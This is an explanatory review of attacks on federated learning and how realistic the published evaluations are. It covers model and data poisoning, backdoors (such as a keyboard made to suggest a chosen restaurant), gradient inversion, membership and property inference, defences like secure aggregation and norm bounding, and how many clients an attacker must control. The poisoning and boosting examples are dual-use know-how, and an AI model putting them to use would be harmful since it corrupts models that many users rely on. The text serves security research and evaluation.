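# Attacks on federated learning: which are realistic and how they should be evaluated

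## How federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, called clients. The clients may be phones, whose users' typing trains a keyboard to predict the next word, or hospitals that want a shared model but are not allowed to pool their patients' records. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server combines the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and both Google and Apple have since used it in their products.

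Federated learning is attractive for privacy because the raw data never reach a data centre. But the server cannot check the data that a client trains on, so a dishonest client can corrupt the shared model. The model update that a client sends back also depends on its data, so anyone who reads the update may learn something about that data.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks each round into five steps. First, the server selects some clients. If the clients are phones, the selected ones are typically idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current model. Each then trains it on its own data and sends the result to the server. The server combines these results and, in the final step, uses the combined result to update the shared model.

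The local training is ordinary gradient descent. The client takes a batch b of its examples and measures the error ℓ(w; b) that a model with parameters w makes on them. It then computes the gradient ∇ℓ(w; b), the direction in which the error rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. After one or more steps, client k has its own parameters w_k, and its update is the difference Δ_k = w_k − w_t from the model w_t that it downloaded. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the number of examples n_k that the client holds:

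w_{t+1} = w_t + (Σ n_k Δ_k) / (Σ n_k)

Both sums run over the clients in the round. (Some systems also multiply the average by a learning rate of the server's own, here set to 1.)

Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 2.00, and three clients take part. Client A holds 100 examples, and its training raises the parameter by 0.40. Client B holds 300 and raises it by 0.20. Client C holds 600 and lowers it by 0.10. Multiplying each change by the client's number of examples and adding the results gives 40 + 60 − 60 = 40. Dividing by the total of 1,000 examples gives 0.04, so the shared parameter moves to 2.04. B's and C's contributions cancel out, which leaves a tenth of A's change because A holds a tenth of the examples.

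The formula does not require A to train honestly, though. If A's owner wants the parameter to be 5.00, it has to move by 3.00, so A can send 3.00 × 10 = 30 instead of 0.40. The average is then 3.00, which moves the parameter to 5.00. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested attackers who multiply the change they want by a "boost factor", the number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's own. This attack works best late in training, when the honest updates are small. A could also lie about how many examples it has if the server relies on clients to report this number. By claiming 8,100 examples, A would raise its weight from 10% to 90%, and even its honest update of 0.40 would then move the model by 0.36.

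### One local step or hundreds

Clients can report after a single step or after many. In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient over all its data and sends that. In FedAvg, it goes through its data E times (each pass is an epoch) in batches of B examples, and so takes

u = E · n_k / B

local steps before it sends anything. With 600 examples, five epochs and batches of 10, that is 300 steps.

McMahan and colleagues introduced FedAvg to reduce communication, which is scarcer than computation on a phone. They tested it against FedSGD on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the images spread at random over 100 clients. A small image classifier needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy, but only 20 rounds of FedAvg with 300 local steps. When they averaged two networks that had been trained from different random parameters, the resulting model performed badly. FedAvg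 seems to avoid this problem because every client starts the round from the same model.

The difference between FedSGD and FedAvg matters a great deal to anyone trying to recover a client's data from its update. With FedSGD, the server receives an exact gradient computed on a model it knows, whereas with FedAvg, as Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, it receives only the cumulative change. If A's update is again 0.40 and the learning rate is 0.1, A's gradient under FedSGD was exactly −4. Under FedAvg, the same update may be the sum of 300 steps, almost all computed on intermediate models that never left A's device, and many different sequences of steps add up to 0.40.

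### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

Researchers distinguish two settings, cross-device and cross-silo. Avent and colleagues describe them roughly as follows.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other devices, up to billions | Organisations, typically 2 to 100 |
| Who takes part in a round | A small sample | Usually everyone |
| How often one client takes part | Probably once in a training run | Every round |
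| Availability | Varies with the time of day; 5% or more drop out mid-round | Almost always available |

The amount of data per client also tends to differ between the two settings, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that a device can hold less than an organisation. Because of these differences, an attacker with one client may be insignificant in a cross-device system but very powerful in a cross-silo one. Client A above held a tenth of the data in its round, which is plausible for a hospital. A phone in a round of a thousand similar phones holds a thousandth, and the server may never select it again.

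In both settings, the data differ from client to client. The usual theory of training assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Real client data are non-IID. People write the same digit with a different slant, kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia, and one user may read a sentence as praise while another reads it as sarcasm. The data are also unbalanced, with some clients holding far more than others.

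Experimenters often have to create such differences artificially. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients saw only two digits. They called this split "pathological". They thought another of their datasets, made from the lines of Shakespeare's plays, was much closer to real use. Each of its 1,146 speaking roles was a client, and some had only a few lines while others had a great many. The split matters for attacks because it determines how much honest updates differ, and a malicious update is easier to hide when they differ more.

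### Where an attacker can stand

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (2022) names three points of attack: a compromised client, the server, and an eavesdropper on the connection between them.

An attacker who controls a client receives the full shared model in every round the client joins. They can corrupt the client's training data (data poisoning) or send any update they choose (model poisoning). Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because the attacker could directly write any update that corrupted data would produce, but it requires control over the training software. The attacker does not see other clients' updates. At most, they can compare one round's model with the next and subtract their own contribution to get the weighted sum of the other updates. When only two organisations take part, that sum is the other organisation's update.

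The server sees far more. In the basic scheme it receives every client's update separately, and reading one may take no cleverness at all. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a next-word model that has a parameter for each word in its vocabulary. The gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so the non-zero entries amount to a list of the words recently typed. An honest-but-curious server, as Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, define it, follows the protocol but may store and analyse everything it receives. A malicious server goes further and alters the model or the protocol so that the updates reveal more. (Google now also runs a different design, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning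 from federated data*, describe: phones upload encrypted training data, which only publicly listed programs on protected server hardware can decrypt.)

An eavesdropper who can read the traffic sees the model the server sends out and the updates the clients send back, but cannot change either. If the connection is encrypted, as is normal on the internet, the eavesdropper can read neither without first breaking into one of the two ends. People who only use the finished model see no updates, but some privacy attacks need only the model.

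### What an attacker may want

Two of the goals concern the model's behaviour. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker sends harmful updates, or trains on corrupted data, to lower the model's overall accuracy, which could harm any of its users.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model err on inputs the attacker chooses and work normally on others. Sun and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

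Sun and colleagues consider backdoors harder to detect than untargeted poisoning, since overall accuracy stays high and the defender does not know what to look for. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless studies untargeted poisoning, arguing that it affects a large population and can also go unnoticed for a long time. The claim that it can go unnoticed seems right only when accuracy drops by a point or two, not when it collapses.

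The remaining goals concern the clients' privacy. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from the gradient or update that a client computed on them. The usual method starts with random data and adjusts it until it produces the gradient the client sent.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Membership is all the attacker learns, but it is sensitive if the data came from, say, an HIV clinic.

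In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about a client's data as a whole that the model was not meant to predict, such as the share of a hospital's patients who smoke. The attacker does not need to identify any single record.

### Four defences

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the design of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. The weighted updates in the example were 40, 60 and −60. If A and B agree on 17, A and C on 500, and B and C on 230, then A sends 40 + 17 + 500 = 557, B sends 60 − 17 + 230 = 273, and C sends −60 − 500 − 230 = −790. The total is still 40. The real protocol uses integers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that each masked number looks entirely random, and it also handles phones that drop out and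 leave their masks uncancelled. In the keyboard case, the server would learn that somebody typed a word, but not who. Secure aggregation offers no protection against poisoning, and it makes poisoning harder to stop because the server can no longer inspect individual updates.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, apply it to whole users. Let d and d′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them lacks everything from one user. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

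Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, an ε of 1 means that one user's data can make no outcome more than 2.7 times as likely, ignoring the tiny δ term. Developers get such a guarantee by clipping every update to a maximum length and adding random noise to the average, in proportion to that maximum. The noise tends to reduce accuracy. With 763,430 users, McMahan and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary training but needed about 60 times the computation. Their ε was 4.6, which allows one user's data to make an outcome up to about 100 times as likely.

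Norm bounding is the clipping step on its own. The server picks a threshold τ and multiplies any update Δ that is longer than τ by τ/‖Δ‖, where ‖Δ‖ is the update's length. With a threshold of 0.5, the three honest updates in the example are unchanged, while A's 30 shrinks to 0.5 and moves the model by 0.05 instead of 3.00. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep each update just below it and move the model a little in every round.

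Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits or removes suspicious updates. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes two simple rules that treat each parameter separately: the median, and the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Given 30, 0.20 and −0.10, the trimmed mean returns 0.20. This removes A's malicious value, but it also removes C's, although C is honest and holds most of the data. If A had been honest, the rule would still have returned 0.20 instead of 0.04. Non-IID data cause this problem because an unusual client and a malicious one can look alike. Other rules judge whole updates. Krum keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several updates chosen that way. Multi-Krum usually performs better in practice, but it had no proof of robustness until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and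 colleagues, 2026) supplied one.

### Possible attacks and threatened systems

An attack can be possible without threatening a given system. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that poisoning is possible against any rule that combines updates linearly, including any weighted average, even if only one participant can send whatever it likes. Client A, for example, can cancel the weight the server gives it by dividing its update by that weight.

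The operator of a keyboard with a billion users cannot conclude much from this theorem, which concerns the worst update a participant could send if nobody checked it. An attacker with a few phones is absent from most rounds, and honest clients keep training the model during those rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues found in experiments that plain averaging still reached high accuracy with the shares of compromised clients that they consider practical for large cross-device systems. They present this as contradicting earlier claims that one compromised client can prevent convergence. The result does contradict those claims as descriptions of practice, but it does not refute the theorem, and a better attack than those tested in 2021 could do more damage.

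Attacks on privacy have the same gap. A server that receives the exact gradient of a single photograph has very different information from one that receives the sum of several hundred updates, each produced by 300 local steps. Du and colleagues rank gradient inversion attacks by what the attacker must know or be able to do. The lowest level requires only what any server has in the basic scheme, such as the model, the update and the number of examples. Higher levels require knowledge of how the client's data are distributed and of its training settings, and the highest requires tampering with the model itself. They consider tampering an excessive assumption because clients could notice it, but this is reassuring only if someone on the client's side checks for it.

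## What a survey of 48 attack papers found

Most published attacks work only under certain conditions, and a reader of any single paper can easily miss how unusual those conditions are. Aidmar Wainakh and colleagues, at universities in Germany and Malaysia, therefore reviewed 48 attack papers and counted their targets, assumptions and test set-ups. Their survey, *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (*Sensors*, December 2022), was partly a response to strong claims, such as one team's verdict that federated learning is "fundamentally broken". They accept that the vulnerabilities exist, but doubt that all of the attacks would work on systems in use.

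### How Wainakh and colleagues chose the papers

The survey is a systematic mapping study, a type common in medicine. It sorts the papers on a topic into categories and counts how many fall into each, which shows where research is concentrated and where it is thin. An ordinary systematic review instead collects evidence on whether a treatment or method works.

Wainakh and colleagues searched four databases for papers that contained "federated learning" or "collaborative learning" together with "inference attack", "privacy attack" or "poisoning attack". They found another 20 possible papers by reading titles in selected journals and conference proceedings and checking the publication lists of well-known researchers. They report 756 candidates in all. They kept papers in English from 2016 to 2021 that dealt with attacks on federated learning, and followed up references to find any they had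 missed. This left 48 papers, because most of the candidates mentioned such attacks without studying them.

Of the 48 papers, 29 cover attacks on privacy and 19 cover attacks that poison the model. The biggest groups are on reconstructing training data (18 papers) and backdoors (13). Eleven papers evaluate existing attacks, and the other 37 propose something new.

Counting papers gives a good picture of what researchers have tried, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the attacks are. This is because an influential paper counts the same as an obscure one, and a type of model that nobody has attacked may be safe or just unexplored.

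### Three gaps in what researchers attacked

Clients are the attackers in 44 of the 48 papers, the server in 15 and an eavesdropper in 10 (some papers consider more than one). When the attacker is a server or an eavesdropper, the aim is almost always to reconstruct training data. The only exceptions in the study's full table are two papers on membership inference, one on property inference and one on backdoors. This is odd because the server is much better placed than a client to attack privacy.

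Wainakh and colleagues suggest that many researchers assume the server is trustworthy or expect secure aggregation to deal with one that isn't. They question both assumptions because companies that hold users' data have suffered many breaches and secure aggregation still adds considerable overhead. Some newer designs also put intermediate servers between the devices and the central server, and each of these could be attacked too.

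Almost all the papers, 46 of the 48, covered attacks on classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Four covered regression, where the model predicts a number, one covered generating data, and one covered clustering it. It is unclear how well the attacks would work on other kinds of model, such as a recommender system that ranks products.

The models were nearly as uniform. Forty-one papers targeted convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Only three papers attacked anything other than a neural network. All three included logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and one also included decision trees. Recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, appeared in two papers, both about backdoors. None of the papers tested a privacy attack on a recurrent network, even though Google's keyboard used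 this type of model.

### Three assumptions that often fail

Wainakh and colleagues also identify three kinds of assumption that real systems often violate. They give examples of each but no counts, so the study does not show how common these assumptions are.

Some attacks need special hyper-parameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. One attack extracts the labels of a client's examples from its gradient, but works only if the batch contains a single example. Two gradient inversion attacks performed well only with batches of fewer than eight examples. Small batches help the attacker because the gradient is an average over the batch, so a batch of one reveals that example's own gradient. Wainakh and colleagues object that developers avoid such small batches because they make the gradient erratic and force a phone to compute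 many more steps. This objection is convincing for a batch of one but less so for eight, since McMahan and colleagues used batches of 10 when they introduced FedAvg. In their set-up, the 300 local steps would probably have hindered an attacker more than the batch size.

Other attacks need many malicious clients, or one that is nearly always present. In the oldest of the 48 papers (Hitaj et al., 2017), the attacker reconstructs other clients' data while taking part in more than 50 rounds in a row. A hospital in a cross-silo system could easily do that, but a phone could not. Even if the server selected a tenth of all phones in every round, far more than a system with millions of users would need, the chance of it picking a given phone 50 times in a row is 1 in 10^50. Poisoning attacks tend to need many malicious clients instead. The leading ones assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious.

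Finally, some attacks depend on how the data are distributed among clients. The attack by Hitaj and colleagues works only if one client holds all the examples of a class, the attacker knows this, and the examples look alike, as images of a single digit do. A backdoor attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 100% success with one malicious client in a single round. But in their test on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, only the attacker had images with the feature that triggered the backdoor. With many honest clients, some will probably have such images too, correctly labelled, and their training will work against the backdoor.

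Wainakh and colleagues also criticise a poisoning paper for using IID data, which contradicts a basic premise of federated learning. The data were unrealistic, but this probably made the attack look weaker than it is. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), for example, deliberately uses IID data on the grounds that poisoning is hardest in that setting. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) likewise cites evidence that such data are easier to defend. An unrealistic assumption can therefore make an attack look either stronger or weaker than it is, and one has to work out which for each attack.

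### Six weaknesses in the experiments

Wainakh and colleagues use the word "fallacies" for six weaknesses in the way researchers tested their attacks. They propose a remedy for each.

| Weakness | Papers | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified datasets | 15 of 48 used only simple or thumbnail-sized images | Test on several datasets of differing complexity, including realistic ones such as skin-cancer images |
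| Datasets not split by user | 37 of 48 | Use data that come from many separate users, such as the five datasets of the LEAF collection |
| Simple models | 21 of the 41 on convolutional networks | Attack the architectures in current use, and deployed systems with several components |
| 100 clients or fewer for a cross-device attack | 27 of 48 (another 13 gave no number) | Use datasets with more than 1,000 clients, or at least discuss how a larger number would change the result |
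| No defence tested | 21 of 48 | Test against the best current defences of the relevant kind |
| Results hard to reproduce | 40 of 48 published no code, and 23 did not name their software | Publish the code and the full set-up, and build on shared frameworks |

Simple images make privacy attacks in particular look more effective, because a small picture with a plain background takes less information to reconstruct. One gradient inversion attack needed about 50 iterations to recover digits from MNIST, but about 500 for CIFAR and for photographs of faces. MNIST was still the most popular dataset, used in 27 papers. It dates from 1998, is small, and comes ready to use with the common software. On the positive side, 41 of the 48 papers used more than one dataset.

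In the 37 papers without user data, researchers took a dataset compiled for centralised training and divided it among simulated clients. Such datasets usually contain equal numbers of each class, unlike real clients' data, and this difference can matter a lot. Two teams had reported 100% success for backdoors on such datasets. Sun and colleagues then used characters handwritten by 3,383 people, treating each writer as a client. They found that success depended mainly on the share of clients that were attackers, and that norm bounding with a little noise was enough to stop the attacks.

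About half of the papers on convolutional networks used simple ones, some with only one or three layers. Tests on simple networks may overstate how well an attack works. For example, an attack by Enthoven and Al-Ars recovers inputs accurately from fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but it does considerably worse once the model has convolutional layers. For backdoors, tests on small networks could instead understate the danger, because researchers suspect that a backdoor occupies spare capacity, and larger networks have more of it. Wainakh and colleagues say that the question needs more work.

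Poisoning and privacy attacks are both easier when there are few clients, because each client then has more weight in the average. Some of the 48 papers contain direct evidence of this. A property inference attack and a backdoor attack both became less successful as the number of clients grew. Only eight papers reported using more than 100 clients, while 27 used at most 100 and 13 gave no number. But many papers do not use the term "cross-device", so Wainakh and colleagues often had to infer that an attack was meant for that setting from whether the paper described clients as individuals with personal data. If some of those researchers would have been content with a claim about hospitals or banks, 100 clients is a realistic number, and even a large one.

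A test without a defence doesn't show whether the attack would work against the measures that a careful operator takes anyway. The study's table suggests that this is mostly a problem in privacy research. Of the 29 papers on privacy attacks, 16 tested no defence, compared with 5 of the 19 on poisoning. Wainakh and colleagues make a sensible exception for cryptographic defences, whose effect on an attack can sometimes be proved. But only an experiment can show how much noise or robust aggregation an attack can withstand, and how well the model still works at that level.

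All 48 papers used public datasets, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the experiments. Without the code, however, researchers have to rebuild an attack before they can compare a new one with it. If the rebuilt version performs badly, they cannot easily tell whether the attack is weak or they missed a detail of the original.

### How much the count proves

Wainakh and colleagues conclude that every one of the 48 papers has at least one of the three assumption issues or six fallacies. This sounds more damning than it is. Forty papers qualify merely because their authors did not publish the code, which has no bearing on whether the attack is realistic. The 48 also include the experiments of Sun and colleagues on backdoors and of Shejwalkar and colleagues on poisoning, both of which Wainakh and colleagues themselves cite as evidence that attacks weaken under realistic conditions. If these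 two papers have a flaw as well, then having one is clearly compatible with being realistic. (Wainakh and colleagues did not spare themselves either. Two of the 48 papers are by Wainakh's own group, and one of these tested no defence.)

It would be more informative to know how many papers have a flaw that makes the attack look stronger than it is, and better still to remove the flaw and run the attack again. A mapping study includes no new experiments, so Wainakh and colleagues had to rely on the few cases where somebody had already rerun an attack without the flaw. Those cases support their suspicion, but they are too few to show how many of the 48 attacks would fail.

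Some of the numbers are also slightly off. The study reports that 48% of the papers have no defence, but 21 of 48 is 44%. It counts 10 papers with an eavesdropper, but its table lists 11. The database hits add up to 1,381 instead of the reported 756, perhaps because the same papers appeared in several databases. None of this affects the conclusions. A more serious concern is that the search terms did not include "backdoor" or "gradient leakage", so the automatic search could have missed papers that use only those terms. The manual search and the references presumably caught the well-known ones.

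The study's main limitation is now its age. An earlier preprint, which Wainakh withdrew in January 2022, gives the third quarter of 2021 as the cut-off for the literature.

### What has changed since 2021

The field has grown a great deal. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) covers more than 200 papers on attacks and defences, and Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reviewed 107 publications on gradient inversion alone. But surveys tend to classify attacks without testing them or counting their assumptions. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, complained that the vast majority of earlier surveys contained no experiments. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) similarly criticises earlier surveys for offering useful taxonomies but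 little detailed analysis. No later survey appears to have repeated Wainakh and colleagues' full count, so the evidence on what has changed comes from partial counts and individual papers.

Researchers now pay much more attention to attacks by the server than they used to. Carletti and colleagues found that the server is now the main attacker in research on gradient inversion, and 11 of the 38 gradient inversion papers that Du and colleagues list consider a malicious server. But this does not quite close the gap that Wainakh and colleagues described. In 2021, they found plenty of research on reconstruction by servers, but a lack of research on membership inference, property inference and poisoning by servers. A survey restricted to gradient inversion cannot show whether researchers have since studied those attacks.

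Researchers have also moved beyond images, but slowly. Of the 38 papers Du and colleagues list, nine deal with text or tables and 29 with images only. In *No More Guessing* (2026), Diana, Xu and colleagues challenged the impression that tables of numbers are less vulnerable than pictures. They attribute this impression partly to reconstructed tables being harder to check, because a person can see whether a recovered photograph looks plausible but not whether a recovered row of numbers does. Carletti and colleagues still list going beyond image classification as an open challenge.

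The batch-size assumption has weakened the most, and needing a batch of one is no longer a good reason to dismiss gradient inversion. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) reports that early gradient inversion attacks deteriorated with batches of more than eight, while a later one handled 48 and another worked on vision transformers, a newer kind of image model. The attack in *SPEAR* (2024) reconstructs batches of up to about 25 images exactly, but it exploits a property of fully connected networks, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the batch size.

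The use of FedAvg is still a better reason to doubt gradient inversion attacks. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of the assumptions behind these attacks, found that those by an honest-but-curious server often work only with FedSGD. A malicious server can handle larger batches more easily, but the survey found that researchers had tested all of the malicious-server attacks on IID data and most of them in a cross-silo setting.

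Testing of defences has improved little, at least in reconstruction papers. In the mapping study's table, 10 of the 18 reconstruction papers (56%) tested none. Du and colleagues list 23 gradient inversion papers from 2022 to 2024 and record no defence for 11 of them (48%), which is a small fall for samples of this size. The two counts are also not fully comparable, because Du and colleagues record only defences that alter the update, for example by adding noise or rounding the numbers. One of their 11 papers is about getting around secure aggregation, a defence they do not count.

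The best later count for poisoning is of papers proposing defences. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 and found that about 30% relied on MNIST, about half used IID data, about 40% used FedSGD and only 24% considered the cross-device setting. They note that the same problems can arise in attack papers, which seems likely because researchers on both sides often copy each other's set-ups. The standard attacks are part of the problem. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose eight representative model poisoning attacks, mostly because they were highly cited, and seven were designed for FedSGD.

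Attack papers vary widely in the number of clients they use. *Partner in Crime* (2024) uses only 10 to 20. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* uses 1,000, of which the server selects 25 in each round, and *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) uses 1,200 genuine clients plus fake ones that the attacker adds. The last two are a clear improvement on the typical experiment before 2021. Across the field as a whole, however, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, find that researchers still commonly let a fixed number of attackers take part in every round and test on simple images. Their own experiments select clients at random and cover text and tables as well as images, but use 100 clients, which Wainakh and colleagues would have considered too few.

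The share of malicious clients has changed less than the total number of clients. In the experiment with 1,000 clients, 20% are malicious, and in the one with 1,200 genuine clients, the attacker adds 240 fake ones, equal to 20% of the genuine clients. Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% practical and describe earlier attacks as needing 20% to 50% to remain effective. Simulating a larger system takes researchers some computing time, but an attacker would have to control many more devices to keep the same share of a larger real system.

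## How many clients an attacker would have to control

An attacker can act only in rounds for which the server selects at least one client the attacker controls. If the server selects clients at random, the expected number of such rounds follows from simple probability. The same calculation shows how much a simulation with 100 clients can exaggerate an attacker's opportunities.

### The chance of selection

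Let M be the attacker's share of all clients and n the number of clients that the server picks per round. Each pick misses the attacker's clients with probability 1 − M, so the chance that a round contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − M)^n

The formula treats the picks as independent, but a server would not pick the same client twice in one round. As Sun and colleagues point out, the number of attackers picked strictly follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, such as dealing cards from a pack. If the system has far more clients than the server picks, the two methods give practically the same answer.

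Suppose a system has one million clients, and the server picks 100 of them in each of 4,000 rounds. This is fairly small, since Sun and colleagues consider ten million or more clients realistic for phones. Over the whole run, the server makes 400,000 selections, an average of 0.4 per client, and about two thirds of the clients never take part.

| Devices the attacker controls | Share of clients (M) | Expected rounds with an attacker, out of 4,000 |
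|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 381 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2,536 |
| 200,000 | 20% | 4,000 |

In the million-client system, an attacker with 100 hacked phones takes part in about one round in 100, and only honest clients train the model in the other 99. In a simulation of 100 clients, one of them malicious, in which the server picks 10 per round, the attacker takes part in a tenth of all rounds and has a tenth of the weight each time. That one client is 1% of the simulation, and 1% of the million-client system would be 10,000 phones.

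On average, the attacker's share of the updates in a round is M, regardless of n. In the simulation, the attacker has a tenth of the weight in a tenth of the rounds, which averages 1%. If all 100 clients took part every time, the attacker would have a hundredth of the weight in every round, which is also 1%. For the 100 hacked phones, the average is 0.01%. Experiments mostly show that n matters little. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round and saw no noticeable effect on most attacks. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) likewise found that their attack on the trimmed mean worked about equally well whether the server picked 1% of the clients or all of them.

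The exception is model poisoning when the server takes a plain average. Nothing then limits the length of an update, and Shejwalkar and colleagues multiplied their malicious updates by a constant such as 10^20. Selecting one malicious client once is enough to wreck the model, so the number of rounds that include an attacker matters more than the attacker's average weight, and this number does rise with n. Norm bounding removes most of this advantage. However, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, observed that honest updates shrink below the threshold as the model converges, while malicious ones stay at the threshold. If the threshold is five times the length of a typical honest update, the attacker's influence can be about 5M.

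Cao and Gong object that security is about the worst case, and that a compromised client could do great damage if the server selected it near the end of training. In the million-client system, 100 compromised phones have about a 10% chance of being selected at least once in the last 10 rounds, and 1,000 have a 63% chance, which is too high to ignore. But an operator who tests the model before releasing it would notice a collapse and could go back to an earlier version. Shejwalkar and colleagues in effect assume that the operator does this, because they record the best accuracy the model reaches in any round. The objection is stronger for a backdoor, which an ordinary accuracy test would miss.

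### Attackers who are always there

Many experiments fix how often an attacker participates. Sun and colleagues mostly used a "fixed frequency" attack, in which one attacker appears at regular intervals, set to match the average under random selection. With 30 clients per round and 3.3% of clients malicious, that average is one attacker per round, so the attack took place every round. Random selection would leave about 36% of rounds without an attacker and put two or more in 26%. In their tests the two versions behaved similarly, though the fixed one was slightly more effective.

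According to *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), this kind of simplification is valid when there are far more clients than attackers and a round contains at most one attacker. In rounds of 30 clients, an attacker share of 0.33% fits the second condition well, but 3.3% does not.

Other experiments are harder to justify. The "persistent" attack in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that the attacker has compromised enough clients for the server to select at least one in every round of the attack. In the million-client system, even getting into 99% of rounds would take about 45,000 phones. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) acknowledges that attackers are rarely selected in many consecutive rounds, so it spreads the attack over random rounds. But it still gives the attacker 50 or 100 of the first 500 rounds,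 which would take roughly 1,050 or 2,230 phones. The paper chose these numbers so that the older attack it compares against would have some success. That is reasonable for comparing two attacks, but it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve in practice.

Chen and colleagues criticise such assumptions with two calculations for a server that picks 10 of 100 clients per round, but neither calculation is quite right.

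The first concerns an attack that needs at least four malicious clients in a round. Chen and colleagues calculate that the attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 clients to get them with 99% probability. This figure assumes that the picks are independent. If clients are picked without replacement, 69 are enough, with a probability of 99.1%, while 68 give 98.9%. The number needed depends much more on how demanding the requirement is than on this correction. With 40 malicious clients, a round would contain four on average, and 36 are enough to put at least one malicious client in 99% of rounds.

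In the second and more important calculation, Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1^5, or 0.001%, and call it "almost impossible". But this is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all of five given rounds, and an attacker with several clients doesn't need the same one picked each time. Someone who controls 10 of the 100 clients, the most that Chen and colleagues consider practical, has a 67% chance of getting at least one into a given round. The chance of doing so five times in a row is about 13%, and over 1,000 rounds such a streak is practically certain. Their conclusion does hold for large systems. An attacker with 100 phones among a million has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting into five given rounds in a row.

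### Which attackers are practical

Probability can be used to calculate how much a given share of the clients would help an attacker, but not how large a share an attacker could get. Shejwalkar and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to determine that share. They describe an attacker by objective, knowledge and capability.

The attacker's objective covers whether they want to disrupt the service or cause particular errors undetected, whether they want wrong answers on all inputs or only some, and whether the wrong answer has to be a specific one. Knowledge covers whether the attacker can see the shared model, and whether they can see honest clients' data or only the data on compromised clients. Capability covers whether the attacker can alter updates directly or only corrupt data, and whether they act once before training or keep adapting during it.

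Shejwalkar and colleagues limit their analysis to untargeted poisoning by an attacker who sees only the data on compromised clients. This leaves eight combinations, of which they rule out six. Two are contradictory, because an attacker who can rewrite a client's update can also see the model on that client. Three would waste the attacker's access, since someone who has broken into the device and can see the model has no reason to settle for corrupting data or for acting only once. The sixth is an attacker who cannot see the model but keeps adapting the corrupted data to it, which they consider impossible. They call the remaining two practical:

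- data poisoning by an attacker who never sees the model and corrupts the data once, before training starts
- model poisoning by an attacker who sees the model whenever the server selects a compromised client, and who adapts each update to it.

Most of this is convincing, but the case against the sixth combination is weaker. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the attacker learns nothing by trying out the app, because the model running on a phone is not the one being trained. A patient attacker could still watch how each released version behaves and adjust the corrupted data before the next release.

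They then set out the ranges they consider practical and compare them with earlier work on untargeted poisoning.

| | Practical range | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and attack | Data poisoning in both settings; model poisoning only in cross-device systems | Model poisoning in cross-silo systems |
| Total clients | Cross-device: 1,000 to 10 billion; cross-silo: 2 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Clients per round | Cross-device: a small fraction; cross-silo: all | All |
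| Compromised share (M) | Up to 0.1% for data poisoning; up to 0.01% for model poisoning | 20% to 50% |
| Poisoned examples per malicious client | Up to 100 times the honest average | About the honest average |

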